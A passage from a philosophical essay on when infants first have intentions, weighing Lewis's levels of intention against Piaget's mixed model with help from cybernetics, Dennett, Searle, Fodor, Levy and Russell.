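In *Shared intentions without a self*, Lewis (2005) dates the child's mental representation of "me" to the second half of the second year. One measure, which Lewis describes in the 2014 book, is whether a child touches her own nose when she sees a mark on it in a mirror. Other signs are pretend play and the use of "me" and "mine".

### Lower levels stay active, and levels can conflict

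When a child reaches a new level in Lewis's theory, the earlier levels remain as they were. An adult planning her day still breathes at Level I and may yawn at Level II when a colleague yawns. In theories like Piaget's, which Lewis calls transformational, later forms of behaviour instead develop out of earlier ones and replace them.

A level therefore belongs to a particular intention rather than to the whole child. This helps explain why the ages given for the levels seem to conflict. Mounoud estimates that Levels I and II cover the first six or seven weeks, whereas Lewis says that smiling remains at Level I until about three months. Yet Lewis credits the two-month-old who pulls the string with a Level III intention. A theory of stages would have to place her at a single stage, but Lewis can say that her pulling is at a higher level than her smiling. This flexibility also means that a surprising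 age is only weak evidence against the scheme.

Lewis's account of the string-puller also shows how an infant can move down a level. The picture and the music appear by accident when she moves, and they give her a desire, which is Level II. At first this makes her move about generally, and then she moves just the arm with the string. When she discovers that she can produce the picture and the music herself, she looks surprised and joyful, and Lewis takes these expressions as the sign that she has reached Level III. When the effect stops, she becomes angry, which he counts as a built-in response to an event and therefore as a return to Level II. Most infants then go back to Level III and pull harder than before, while a few become so upset that they can't continue. Lewis thinks transformational theories have trouble with this kind of regression, since they have to explain how an infant can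 return to behaviour she has outgrown.

If several levels are active at once, their intentions can also conflict. Lewis mentions someone who wants a glass of water while working on a problem. She can act on the desire and keep working, so these two intentions don't conflict. But he thinks the same arrangement can explain the kind of inner conflict that interested Freud. In the later book, Lewis gives the clearer example of a person who decides not to have dessert and then eats it. In the five-level scheme, she consciously intends to refuse it and at a lower level intends to eat it.

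By 2014 he describes such cases as conflicts between the conscious self and the "machinery" of the self, a highly organised set of evolved processes that runs the body and handles many of our dealings with the world. He rejects the Freudian picture of an unconscious with a will of its own. His explanation seems to work just as well if only the conscious self has an intention, though one could still call what the machinery does intentional. This suggests that inner conflict by itself gives little support to the all-systems view.

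### What moves a child from one level to the next

Lewis says that cognitive and emotional growth underlie the sequence. Infants remember more and get better at representing things, and their few broad feelings divide into many distinct ones. Genes and experience contribute to both kinds of growth.

The later book gives a timetable for the emotional part. According to Lewis, a newborn shows distress, pleasure and interest. By three months she also shows joy, sadness and disgust. Other researchers have reported that anger first appears between four and six months, but Lewis reports seeing it in two-month-olds. Fear of strangers comes at about seven or eight months, because the infant has to compare the stranger's face with the faces she remembers. Embarrassment, empathy and jealousy follow in the second half of the second year, once she has an idea of herself. Pride, shame and guilt come between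 two and a half and three years, when she can also judge her actions against a standard.

The two kinds of growth work together in the fear of strangers, a new emotion that depends on memory. This fear gives the infant a new goal, to get away from the stranger. If we combine the timetable with the 1990 scheme, the infant would not have all the primary emotions required for Level IV until eight or nine months, about when Piaget's infants begin to coordinate means and ends.

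Lewis asks why better memory and more varied emotions should change the level of a child's *intentions*, and says that the answer is less obvious than it looks. Higher levels need greater capacities, but a child could acquire the capacities and still not form higher-level intentions. He answers that if every goal-directed system has intentions, as his thesis holds, then new capacities bring new goals, and new goals are new intentions. This explains why intentions would multiply and vary, but not why they should form these five levels in this order. It also gives anyone who doubts the thesis no further reason to accept it.

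Lewis admits that he hasn't explained how a child moves from level to level, and that his suggestions about the processes "have not been as explicit as is possible". He also says it is unclear what makes the emotions divide, although he suspects maturation.

### The T-cell, the leaf and the benefits of the view

Lewis also has to assign a level to the intentions he ascribes to the T-cell and the leaf. He places cells at Level I. The leaf is harder to place because it responds to light, and Lewis treats a response that depends on an outside event as the mark of Level II.

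Lewis says that all intentions have desires, so in both examples he is claiming more than goal-directedness. At Level I a desire can be as simple as a state of approach or avoidance, and a T-cell does approach the protein. But if its desire is nothing more than its approach, the desire can't explain why it approaches. A newborn's face and voice at least suggest that she feels something. Lewis offers nothing comparable for the leaf, so he extends intention to plants and cells because of his definition, not because of evidence about them. Later theorists have disagreed with him, and with each other, about where intention begins.

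The main benefit Lewis claims for the view is that he never has to explain how a creature without intentions comes to have them. He also thinks it avoids attributing adult intentions to infants, which would leave no development to study. With levels, intention can be present at birth and still change. The levels also place consciousness at the top without requiring it for intention at every level.

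Lewis suggests that other abilities can be ordered in the same way. An animal that hides from a predator by changing colour practises deception at Level I, while a person who tells a lie, knowing what she is doing and what effect it will have on her listener, practises it at Level V. He thinks the scheme could also help to compare species and to describe how children come to understand causes. The view is attractive because it draws attention to a function that the two cases of deception share, but most people would hesitate to say that the animal is deceiving anyone in the same sense as the liar.

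Lewis calls the scheme one of many possible explanations, says it raises more questions than it answers, and hopes it will at least be useful for further work. He also grants that a mechanistic account, with no intentions at any level, could more simply explain what the infants did with the string.

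## Two views on which intention never has to emerge: mechanism and the intentional stance

If a mechanistic account can explain the string-pulling more simply, as Lewis grants, it isn't obvious why anyone should bring in intention, at two months or later, and a mechanist thinks nobody should. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks talk of intentions is worth keeping because we can use it to predict behaviour, even if the mechanist is right about the causes. Someone who holds either view doesn't have to explain how a child who lacked intention comes to have it.

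### Purpose as feedback

Lewis contrasts the mechanist view of human nature, in which forces act on the person, with one in which the person acts on those forces. His example is how boys and girls come to behave differently. A mechanist may cite hormones, or parents' praise for playing with some toys and not others. Lewis regards hormones and praise as raw material from which the child constructs thoughts such as "I am a girl" and "girls behave this way". She then acts on these thoughts because she wants the praise. The mechanist explains behavior without referring to such thoughts, in adults as well as in children.

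Explanations of behaviour in terms of hormones and rewards seem to leave out that behaviour is often aimed at something. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) showed how to describe this in terms that apply equally to machines and organisms. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

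"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock fails this test because its hands move towards no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo passes because it works by negative feedback, in which its remaining error controls what it does next so as to reduce that error.

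One of their examples is a machine that steers towards a light. To see how the loop works, suppose that the machine repeatedly measures the angle between its heading and the lamp, and each time turns towards the lamp by *k* times that angle. If the error is *e*, the next error is

*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*.

If the lamp is 40 degrees to the left and *k* is 0.5, the machine turns 20 degrees, which leaves an error of 20. The next two turns reduce the error to 10 and then 5. If someone moves the lamp, the error changes and the machine turns towards the new position. But if *k* is 2.5 and the lamp starts 40 degrees to the left again, the machine turns 100 degrees and overshoots, leaving the lamp 60 degrees to its right. The next turn leaves the lamp 90 degrees to its left, and the one after that leaves it 135 degrees to its right.

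Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

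In the loop, the present error causes the present turn, so a mechanist can accept that behaviour has a purpose without supposing that a later event causes an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had been wrong to discard purpose along with backward causation. They began from voluntary actions such as drinking, where a person selects a purpose and the muscles follow without further instruction. Readers could conclude from the paper either that intention is superfluous or, as would suit Lewis, that even a torpedo has a simple form of it.

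Purpose can't consist only of feedback during an action, though. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the movement on the way, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues still class the strike as purposeful. They also say that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, but a person looking for butter in an empty refrigerator gets no signals from the butter. Something in her must stand for it, as the setting on a thermostat stands for 20 degrees. A mechanist can allow such inner states, since they are causes like any others, but his account then contains something very like a representation of a goal. This brings it much closer to accounts that refer to intentions than he may have wanted.

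### What Lewis's concession costs him

Lewis's position on mechanism shifts somewhat over his article. At first he argues that simple association has trouble explaining the infants' behaviour. If the picture and music had merely trained a habit of pulling, the habit might continue for a while after they stopped, but it shouldn't grow stronger, and it did. An associative theorist has to add that the missing reward produces frustration. Lewis thinks this requires too many extra structures, though whether it does is a question for the experiments. Near the end he makes his concession to mechanism, but still chooses a view in which representations, plans and desires are the units of human life.

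Lewis wants to study how intention develops, so he picks a description that includes intentions. He defends this choice with the philosopher Richard Rorty's idea that only descriptions of the world, not the world by itself, can be true or false. His interest in how intention develops justifies his choice of topic, but it doesn't give a mechanist a reason to change their mind.

Given this concession, Lewis can no longer use the string-pulling as evidence that a two-month-old has intentions. It only illustrates how someone who already credits her with intentions would describe her behaviour. The concession also weakens his objection to Piaget. Lewis imagines a mechanist asking why, if Piaget can explain early behaviour without intention, he needs it to explain similar behaviour later. One can avoid this question by crediting the child with intentions throughout, as Lewis does, or by never doing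 so. Lewis could reply that nearly everyone credits adults with intentions. This is a fair reason to resist the mechanist, but Piaget credits adults with intentions too. And if Lewis may choose a description that suits his interests, it's hard to see why Piaget may not choose one on which intention begins at nine months.

Still, the concession doesn't refute Lewis. An engineer can explain every movement of a lift by its motor and cables, and it remains true that the lift goes to the fourth floor when someone presses the button. Lewis needs a reason to keep describing a system in terms of intention even where a causal explanation succeeds.

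### Dennett's three stances

Dennett gives such a reason. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

- From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its design requires. An alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, and we needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills it with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.
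- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The rules of thumb for the third strategy are to assume that the agent believes the relevant truths its experience has made available, and to start its list of desires with things like survival, food and comfort. If a woman has seen butter in the refrigerator and is sitting in front of dry bread, we can predict, without knowing anything about her muscles, that she will get up and walk round the chair in her way.

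The strategy also works on much simpler things. A clam that "believes" there is danger keeps its shell shut, and a gardener in a place with late storms should plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to the ground, but that one can trick it into taking another. Dennett does not extend the strategy to everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but he excludes it because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

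Dennett concludes that a system really has beliefs if the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. His argument is mostly about beliefs and desires, but it extends naturally to intentions. A system intends an outcome if attributing that intention to it is part of a reliable and simple way of predicting its behaviour. There is then no further question of whether it really intends the outcome.

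A mechanist could accept most of this. Dennett points out that a Skinnerian behaviourist might treat "he wants ice cream" as shorthand for a history in which eating ice cream had rewarding results. The stance leaves open what goes on inside the system, so it doesn't compete with a causal explanation.

Newell's account of knowledge, on which Lewis drew for his second kind of intention, leaves this open too. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) addressed artificial-intelligence researchers, who normally described a program at the "symbol level", by its data structures and the operations on them. He proposed a level above this, at which one describes an agent only by its knowledge and goals. One can then predict the agent's actions using his principle of rationality. Under this principle, according to the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *The Knowledge Level*, an agent that knows an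 action will lead to one of its goals will select that action. Without knowing how a chess program stores positions, for example, one can say that it won't take a knight because it knows that this would lose a rook.

Murdock (1997) summarizes Newell's levels as levels of analysis of a computer system. Descriptions at both levels apply to the same machine at the same time, and a program doesn't move from one level to the other as it improves. Lewis instead describes a hierarchy of knowledge within each system and makes it part of a sequence that children pass through. He can use Newell's account to ascribe knowledge and goals to an infant without saying how her brain implements them, but the account doesn't support the idea that intentions develop through ordered levels.

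### Whether the patterns are real

One objection to Dennett's view is that it makes intentions a mere convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised it by imagining Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. They could predict what we do without attributing beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing them to it. It seems to follow that we have intentions from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

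Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and they couldn't tell from physics what those ways have in common. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

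In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes this more precise with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. One can always transmit the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, a much shorter message is enough. Any stray dots must be listed as exceptions, and with enough of them the message is no shorter than the full list. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list. He answers the charge of convenience by adding that this is so whether or not anyone can find that description.

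He applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. In principle, trillions of cells could be arranged into a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean calculating all those cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can instead work out White's best move and predict that one. She will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly, but she will do far less work.

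I find it useful to separate two claims here, because the test establishes only one of them.

It shows that a regularity in behaviour doesn't depend on who is looking, but not that the regularity consists of intentions, since a description that never mentions aims might be just as short. Wallace (2024) uses Dennett's idea to relate the different objects that physics describes at different scales, and thinks that real patterns are only part of the answer.

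Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns may fit the same behaviour equally well. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her successfully most of the time, but they fail on different occasions. Brown may correctly predict that she will kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't, yet Brown's overall record may be no better. Dennett thinks there might then be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. In practice he expects such ties to be very rare for adults, because an interpretation has to fit so much behaviour. An infant does much less, so one observer may say that the string-puller wants the picture back and another that she wants to make something happen, and perhaps there is no fact about which of them is right.

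### When the stance starts to pay

On Dennett's view, asking when intention begins means asking when it becomes useful to treat a child as a rational agent. He thinks this is a matter of degree, and he uses a thermostat to explain why. We could say that it believes the room is too cold, but it would control the water level in a tank just as well if we connected it to one, so very little ties its inner state to heat. Now suppose we enable it to see when people are shivering, and give it enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes its states more definitely about heat. Dennett says that there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires a representation of the world.

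The same reasoning applies to infants. If a newborn sucks on whatever touches her lips, "she wants milk" adds little to what that rule already predicts. A ten-month-old who pushes a cushion aside to get a toy may also pull away a blanket or crawl round a box. An observer who relies on rules needs a new one for each obstacle, whereas "she wants the toy and thinks it's behind there" covers them all. Piaget's separation of means and end would then matter because it lets the intentional description replace many more rules, even if nothing new has appeared inside the child.

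Lewis accuses Piaget of adopting an intentional stance only from a certain point in development. Dennett would see nothing wrong with this, since he thinks we should change stances when doing so helps us predict behaviour. He would object only if Piaget took the change of stance to show that intention had suddenly emerged. The stance adds little in the case of Lewis's leaf, because "it grows towards the light" predicts what the leaf will do about as well as any account of what it wants.

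How much a description has to simplify, and how many errors we should tolerate in return, are practical matters. Two psychologists could therefore agree about everything an infant does and still disagree about whether the intentional stance is worth taking toward the infant yet.

### Searle on original and derived aboutness

Searle denies that successful prediction is enough. As Allen (2001) reports in *Intentionality*, Searle holds that human mental states are about things in their own right because they involve understanding. He thinks a computer program could pass for a person in conversation without understanding anything. Its states would be about things only in a metaphorical sense, derived from the people who use it. Similarly, one could argue that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees only because the householder wants the room at that temperature and set the dial.

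If Searle is right, giving the thermostat eyes, ears and fuel dealers will not give it an intention, however well the intentional stance predicts its behavior. Nobody set the infant to want the picture, so any intention she has is her own, but this doesn't tell us when she first has one. Lewis reports that Searle traces intentions to specific properties of the human brain, and a two-month-old has a human brain, though an immature one. A leaf has no users from whom it could derive an aim, so on Searle's view Lewis's talk of its intention would presumably be just a figure of speech.

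Allen complains that Searle's notion of understanding isn't entirely clear, so it is especially hard to apply to a child who can't yet speak. He also reports Dennett's reply that human aboutness is derived too. Our bodies serve as survival machines for our genes, and Dennett argues that we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they evolved for.

This reply seems to me only partly successful, because "derived" has changed its meaning.

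A thermostat's setting depends on people who read it and care about the temperature, whereas natural selection can't read or care about anything. Searle can grant that evolution gave a woman the capacity to want butter and still insist that the wanting is hers, whether or not anyone interprets her. But he then has to explain what about a brain makes this difference, and calling it "understanding" doesn't explain it.

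## Can intention arise in a system that had none?

Searle's view leaves open when a child's brain first supports an intention. The mixed model says this happens some time after birth, and Lewis gives three arguments against that model. He presents them together in a few paragraphs, but they need different replies. He says only that the mixed model seems to him "the most difficult model to justify", and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

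### The argument from creation

Lewis asks how a child could get from lacking a mental state to having it.

1. Intention is a mental state, as believing and hoping are.
2. On the mixed model, a child at first has no intentions and later has some.
3. Nobody can explain how a mental state comes from its absence.
4. So we should prefer a view on which intention never has to be created.

The best reply is that people often develop capacities that they, and all their parts, once lacked. A newborn can't walk, and none of her muscles or nerves will ever walk by itself, but she walks at about a year old. Lewis accepts this kind of change for self-awareness, which he calls a "new emergent structure" at Level V and compares to the wetness of water. No single water molecule is wet, but chemists can explain much of water's wetness by how its molecules attract one another and cling to surfaces. The comparison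 therefore helps Piaget more than Lewis, because it suggests that a new property can still be explained.

Lewis could answer that self-awareness is an easier case. It is knowledge about one's own knowledge, so it grows out of something already mental, whereas the mixed model seems to get a mental state from nothing mental. But Piaget allowed the newborn some consciousness of what is desirable or painful, so the newborn already has something mental to start from.

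We can sketch how the change might happen. Suppose an infant can want things, remember an outcome that is no longer present, and learn which of her movements produce which effects. None of these is an intention. Someone can want rain, remember last week's rain and know how to open an umbrella without intending anything. But if wanting the remembered outcome leads the infant to choose the movement that produces it, she has most of what we mean by an intention. This sketch is far from a theory of development, but it casts doubt on the third premise.

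The philosopher Donald Davidson was more pessimistic. He thought mental states depend on one another so closely that a creature can't have them one at a time, which makes it hard to describe a child who is halfway to having them. Levy, in *The Priority of Intentional Action*, quotes him as seeing "a perhaps insuperable problem" in fully describing how thought emerges. If Davidson is right, the sketch above may be too simple, since wanting and remembering may not be separate ingredients. Still, our inability to describe the halfway stage is poor evidence that children never pass through it.

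Lewis also considers keeping Piaget's sequence but moving it earlier, so that two-month-olds already affect their surroundings on purpose. He thinks this would either squeeze the whole development into the first two months or make intention innate. The first option is still a mixed model, though, and two months may be long enough for a newborn to acquire intention.

So the argument from creation isn't a reason to reject the mixed model. It does show that the model needs an account of what the child gains and how, and Piaget gave only part of one. Lewis also has to explain how goals arose, because goal-directed organisms presumably came from chemicals that had none.

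### The argument from similar behaviour

The next argument spells out the mechanist's challenge to Piaget.

1. We can explain some of an infant's early behaviour without crediting her with intentions.
2. Some of her later behaviour is similar.
3. We should explain similar behaviour in similar ways.
4. So if we don't need intention to explain the early behaviour, we don't need it to explain the later behaviour.

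Lewis uses the same reasoning in the other direction, arguing that since we credit the older child with intentions, we should credit the younger one with them too.

Lewis gives the example of an infant reaching for a toy that is then hidden. Before about eight months, she stops reaching when the toy goes out of sight, but after that age she keeps reaching. Lewis describes two explanations. In the first, the younger infant's reaching belongs to a scheme that joins reaching with seeing, so she stops when she can no longer see the toy. Once her memory has matured, she goes on "seeing" the toy in memory, so she keeps reaching. In the second, she reaches at every age because she wants the toy, but she forgets it and gives up until she is old enough to remember it.

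In both explanations, the change is in the infant's memory. Lewis thinks this is a difficulty for the first explanation, because if the early reach had no intention, it is hard to see how remembering the toy could give the later reach one. The difficulty does not arise if the infant wanted the toy all along.

A defender of the mixed model should question the second premise, since two actions can look alike but show different things about the child. A two-year-old who recites "one, two, three" while touching three spoons sounds like a four-year-old who is counting them. If only the older child can also say how many spoons there are and notice when someone takes one away, we say that only she is counting, because her recital belongs to a different set of abilities. Similarly, Piaget relied on what else the older infant could do, such as moving a cushion to reach the toy.

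Better memory may also be part of what the younger infant needed to have an intention. If intending an outcome requires keeping it in mind while it is absent, then the growth of memory is one of the ways intention emerges, rather than a competing explanation of the new behaviour. But if wanting a toy in plain view and reaching for it is enough, then Lewis is right that the younger infant already has an intention, and memory only makes it last longer. We can't decide between these criteria by observing the reaching alone.

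The hidden-toy test doesn't even show that the older infant is guided by where the toy is. Lewis mentions that a ten-month-old who has found an object in one place may search there again after watching it move to another. She may be looking for the object, or she may be repeating an action that worked last time. By Piaget's fifth stage, children no longer make this mistake. Anyone who uses the hidden-toy test to date intention to eight months therefore also has to explain this later error.

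The third premise is also odd for Lewis to rely on, because he doubts that any pattern of behaviour is decisive evidence of intention. If that doubt is justified, the similarity between an early reach and a late one can't show that the same mental state underlies both.

This is still the most useful of the three arguments. It works against someone who attributes intention to children from a certain age only because they seem more grown-up. But Piaget gave a criterion, the separation of means and end, so the argument works against him only if that criterion is bad or younger infants already meet it. Lewis gives reasons for thinking the criterion is bad, but they are independent of this argument.

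### The argument from discovery

Lewis says that the child has to discover intention, "like other ideas", and he asks how she could discover it if she doesn't already have it. He takes the problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who raised it in 1975 against theories of how people learn concepts. The same problem can be raised against Piaget.

1. On the mixed model, the child has to discover intention.
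2. To discover something of this kind, she must first be able to form a hypothesis about it.
3. If she can form the hypothesis, she already has the idea of intention.
4. So a child who lacks intention can't come to have it by discovering it.

Lewis adds that it doesn't help to say the child borrows the idea from adults' language, because Piaget places the idea among the structures in her own head.

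To follow Fodor's reasoning, suppose a learner has to work out which cards an invented word applies to, and the answer is every card that is green or triangular. She looks at some cards, guesses what the right ones have in common, and checks the guess against more cards. To guess correctly, she has to think of the cards *as* green or triangular, which already requires the concept *green or triangular*. Testing the guess can teach her that the word goes with this concept, but it can't give her the concept. Fodor held that only forming and testing hypotheses counted as learning, so he concluded that nobody can learn a new concept.

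*Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) traces how this conclusion changed. In his earlier work Fodor held that nearly all concepts we express in single words are innate, but he allowed that people might learn complex concepts by assembling simpler ones. In 2008 he withdrew that exception and claimed that the idea of learning a concept is confused. He also gave up the claim that unlearned concepts must be innate, because a person could acquire a concept without learning it, for instance by swallowing a pill or having an operation. He proposed that ordinary concepts come from biological processes that involve no reasoning.

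This change matters for Lewis's use of the argument, although he wrote too early to know of it. If Fodor's later position is right, a child can come to have a concept she lacked, but not by learning it. A defender of the mixed model could likewise say that infants don't learn to intend, and that intention appears as the brain matures, much as teeth grow. Margolis and Laurence think that Fodor's biological account of concepts is unworkable, but someone can explain the first intentions by maturation without explaining concepts that way.

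Fodor's argument also has many critics. Margolis and Laurence imagine a dancer who has missed a class and has to learn Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves in a fixed order. She watches the others, forms an idea of the sequence, sees that it is wrong and corrects it. Eventually she realises that she has left out one move, before the final turn, and is sure of the answer. She puts the full sequence together in her mind only after that. She had all the evidence before she had the complete concept, so she didn't need the concept to collect the evidence.

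If she is less sure, she may form the complete idea first and watch again to check it. Margolis and Laurence think this is still learning. One can say that her careful watching taught her the concept and the check taught her that this is the dance the others are doing, or one can treat the learning as a longer event that includes both the watching and the check. They also describe learning without any hypothesis, as when someone who has the concepts *black* and *swan* sees a black swan for the first time and forms a new concept.

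The dancer and the birdwatcher build their concepts out of ones they already have, so these examples don't show how anyone learns a concept that has no parts. Fodor thought most everyday concepts had no parts. Other critics reject his picture of learning more generally. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey denies that learning a concept is the same as forming and confirming a hypothesis. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) argues that Fodor left out the structural processes of development, through which a more powerful system might organise itself without combining existing concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science and information theory to argue that people do learn new concepts in an important sense.

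But even if Fodor was right about concepts, his argument doesn't bear on when infants first have intentions, because having an intention is different from having the *concept* of intention. A baby can be set on getting a toy without any idea of what an intention is, just as she can digest milk without any idea of digestion. Lewis would have to agree, since he credits his cat with the intention of reaching his lap but doubts that the cat is aware of having one. In the argument from discovery, he seems to confuse two questions that he keeps apart at the start of his article.

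Fodor's problem is more relevant if we apply it to what an infant intends. To intend to get the toy, she may need to be able to represent the toy, or herself holding it, and we can ask how she could acquire that ability. This is a fair question about the *contents* of intentions. But it arises for any theory on which infants come to represent things they couldn't represent before, including Lewis's own, so it gives us no reason to prefer the all-systems view. Of the three arguments, this one is the weakest against the mixed model.

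### Whether a gradual beginning is a beginning

The idea that intention emerges can also seem suspicious because nobody can name the day on which a child first intends something. A baby changes so little from one day to the next that it looks arbitrary to say it has an intention on Tuesday but had none on Monday. One might conclude that there is no real difference between having intentions and lacking them, or that they must have been there from the start.

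This reasoning supports opposite conclusions, depending on where it starts. Suppose a newborn has no intentions, and a child without intentions one day also lacks them the next. Applying the second claim 730 times gives us a two-year-old without intentions, and continuing gives us an adult without any. We can also start with an adult who has intentions today and reason that she had them yesterday, and so on back to her birth and then to the fertilised egg. The two arguments seem equally good, but at least one must be wrong because their conclusions conflict. The sensible lesson is that a difference too small to notice from one day to the next can add up to a large one.

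The same is true of many ordinary words. No single lost hair makes a man bald, yet some men are bald and others aren't. For some infants, too, it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that they intend what they do. Piaget's baby with the cord could be one of them, and further observation might not settle his case. Someone who goes to the shop for butter would still clearly have an intention.

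Lewis can still appeal to gradual change. If early and late behaviour differ only in degree, as Piaget sometimes said, perhaps the newborn has a small degree of intention. But gradual growth can start from something or from nothing. Children grow taller by degrees from some height at birth, while they learn to read by degrees after being unable to read at all. We need other evidence to decide which of these intention resembles.

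The mixed model can allow a vague boundary between having and lacking intentions, but it depends on clear cases at both ends. Lewis challenges the lower end with a three-day-old baby attached to a device that supplies a sweet liquid when she sucks at a certain rate. Within a few minutes she changes her sucking to get the liquid. Piaget would have called this a habit. If newborns turned out to do such things flexibly and because they wanted the result, the mixed model would lose its clearest example of a child without intentions.

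### Whether intentional action comes before intention

So far the dispute has concerned whether a child's behaviour has an intention behind it. Most philosophers of action would accept this framing. What they call the standard story explains intentional action in terms of intention. It holds that someone acts intentionally when an intention causes her body to move in the appropriate way.

Levy argues for the opposite order. His claim is about concepts. He calls one concept prior to another if we need to be able to recognise instances of the first to recognise instances of the second, but not the other way round. His argument has three main premises.

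1. Infants recognise intentional action before they recognise intention.
2. Both concepts keep roughly the same content from infancy to adulthood.
3. The two concepts are neither independent of each other nor dependent on each other in both directions.
4. So the concept of acting intentionally is prior to the concept of intending.

The evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that measure how long infants look at events, on the assumption that they look longer when surprised. In one study that Levy cites, a beanbag flew onto a puppet stage, and then a hand appeared. Infants looked longer if the hand came from the side where the beanbag had landed, as if they had expected it where the throw began. They showed no such difference when a toy train appeared in place of the hand. Levy takes results like this to mean that infants connect an action with an agent who could have done it,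 and he thinks they can recognise intentional action by three to six months.

Levy looks at failed actions to find out when infants recognise intention. If a hand reaches for a ball and grasps it, the result shows an infant what the action was for, but if the hand falls short, she has to infer the goal. Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman showed infants a hand reaching over a barrier towards a ball, and then removed the barrier. The 10- and 12-month-olds were surprised when the hand still took the curved route, whether or not the earlier reach had succeeded. The 8-month-olds were surprised only if it had succeeded. Levy infers that infants begin to recognise intentions at around ten months.

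A less interesting possibility is that younger infants understand that people intend things but find a reach that stops in mid-air harder to interpret. Levy points out that theorists who credit infants with a full set of mental concepts from early on have to explain why success with failed actions comes later, and they could explain it this way. He also considers the opposite view, that infants merely learn rules about how hands and objects move, and argues that it needs a new rule for almost every experiment. That objection seems stronger to me than his case for a gap between the two concepts.

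Levy's conclusion doesn't directly support either Lewis or Piaget, because it is about recognising intentions, not having them. He also writes mainly about what Searle calls prior intentions, whereas Lewis credits the two-month-old with an intention in action. The infant could pull the string on purpose long before she could plan anything, and longer still before she understood anyone else's plans.

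But Levy disagrees with Lewis about plants. He describes a sunflower that follows the sun and a missile that follows heat as goal-directed but "clearly not agentive". An infant who could recognise only goal-directedness would therefore not yet have the concept of intentional action. Lewis's leaf would fail Levy's test for acting intentionally, let alone for having an intention. Levy treats his examples as obvious and doesn't defend them, so Lewis could reject them, but they show how far the all-systems view departs from how philosophers of action ordinarily use these words.

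### Intention as an immature action

Lewis's argument from creation began with the premise that intention is a mental state. Russell (2018) denies this in *Intention as action under development*. He holds that an intention is an action at an early stage of its development, related to the finished action as a tadpole is to a frog. A tadpole is an immature frog, not a separate thing that causes a frog to appear.

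Russell's theory is meant to handle three cases in which someone intends to do something but doesn't seem to be doing it. She may only be preparing, like a woman writing "butter" on a shopping list. She may have taken no steps at all, like someone who means to write a book review next month. Or the action may be impossible, as when the shop she plans to visit has closed down for good. Russell argues that there is an action in each case, but it isn't mature. If there were no action for the intention to belong to, the intention would seem to be a separate state of mind.

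The philosopher Michael Thompson holds a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to intend something is to be in progress towards doing it, even if one has made so little progress that it would be odd to say one is doing it. This gives a neat account of what planning an action and performing it intentionally have in common, since in both cases the person is on the way to completing the action.

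This theory has the most difficulty with someone who intends to act but has taken no steps. A tadpole swims and eats, so we can point to the young frog. If a woman means to write a review next month and is now asleep, it is difficult to point to any part of the writing. Something about her mind seems to distinguish her from someone with no plans to write. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, says more about what the action consists of. He argues that an intention includes smaller actions that coordinate the rest of what a person does, such as, perhaps, keeping a weekend free for the review. That helps with people who have begun to arrange things around a plan, but less with the sleeping woman, who has arranged nothing.

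If Russell is right, the argument from creation loses its first premise, and we no longer have to explain how a child acquires a special mental state. We would still have to explain how she comes to *act* rather than merely move, and Lewis could raise all the same questions about action that he raised about intention.

The tadpole comparison could also mislead us about infants. Russell uses it for stages of a single action, such as planning to buy butter and then buying it, not for stages of childhood. A newborn's sucking is not the first stage of an action she will finish as an adult. Lewis might still use the comparison to say that a newborn's intentions are immature versions of an adult's. But we call a tadpole an immature frog because we have watched tadpoles turn into frogs. Lewis and Piaget disagree partly about whether sucking turns into planning or only comes before it in the same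 child.

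## Does the hierarchy of levels contain a threshold of its own?

On Lewis's scheme, a child has intentions from birth but acquires other things, such as representation, as she moves up the levels. Mounoud thinks representation gives Lewis the same difficulty that Lewis found in Piaget.

### The arrival of representation

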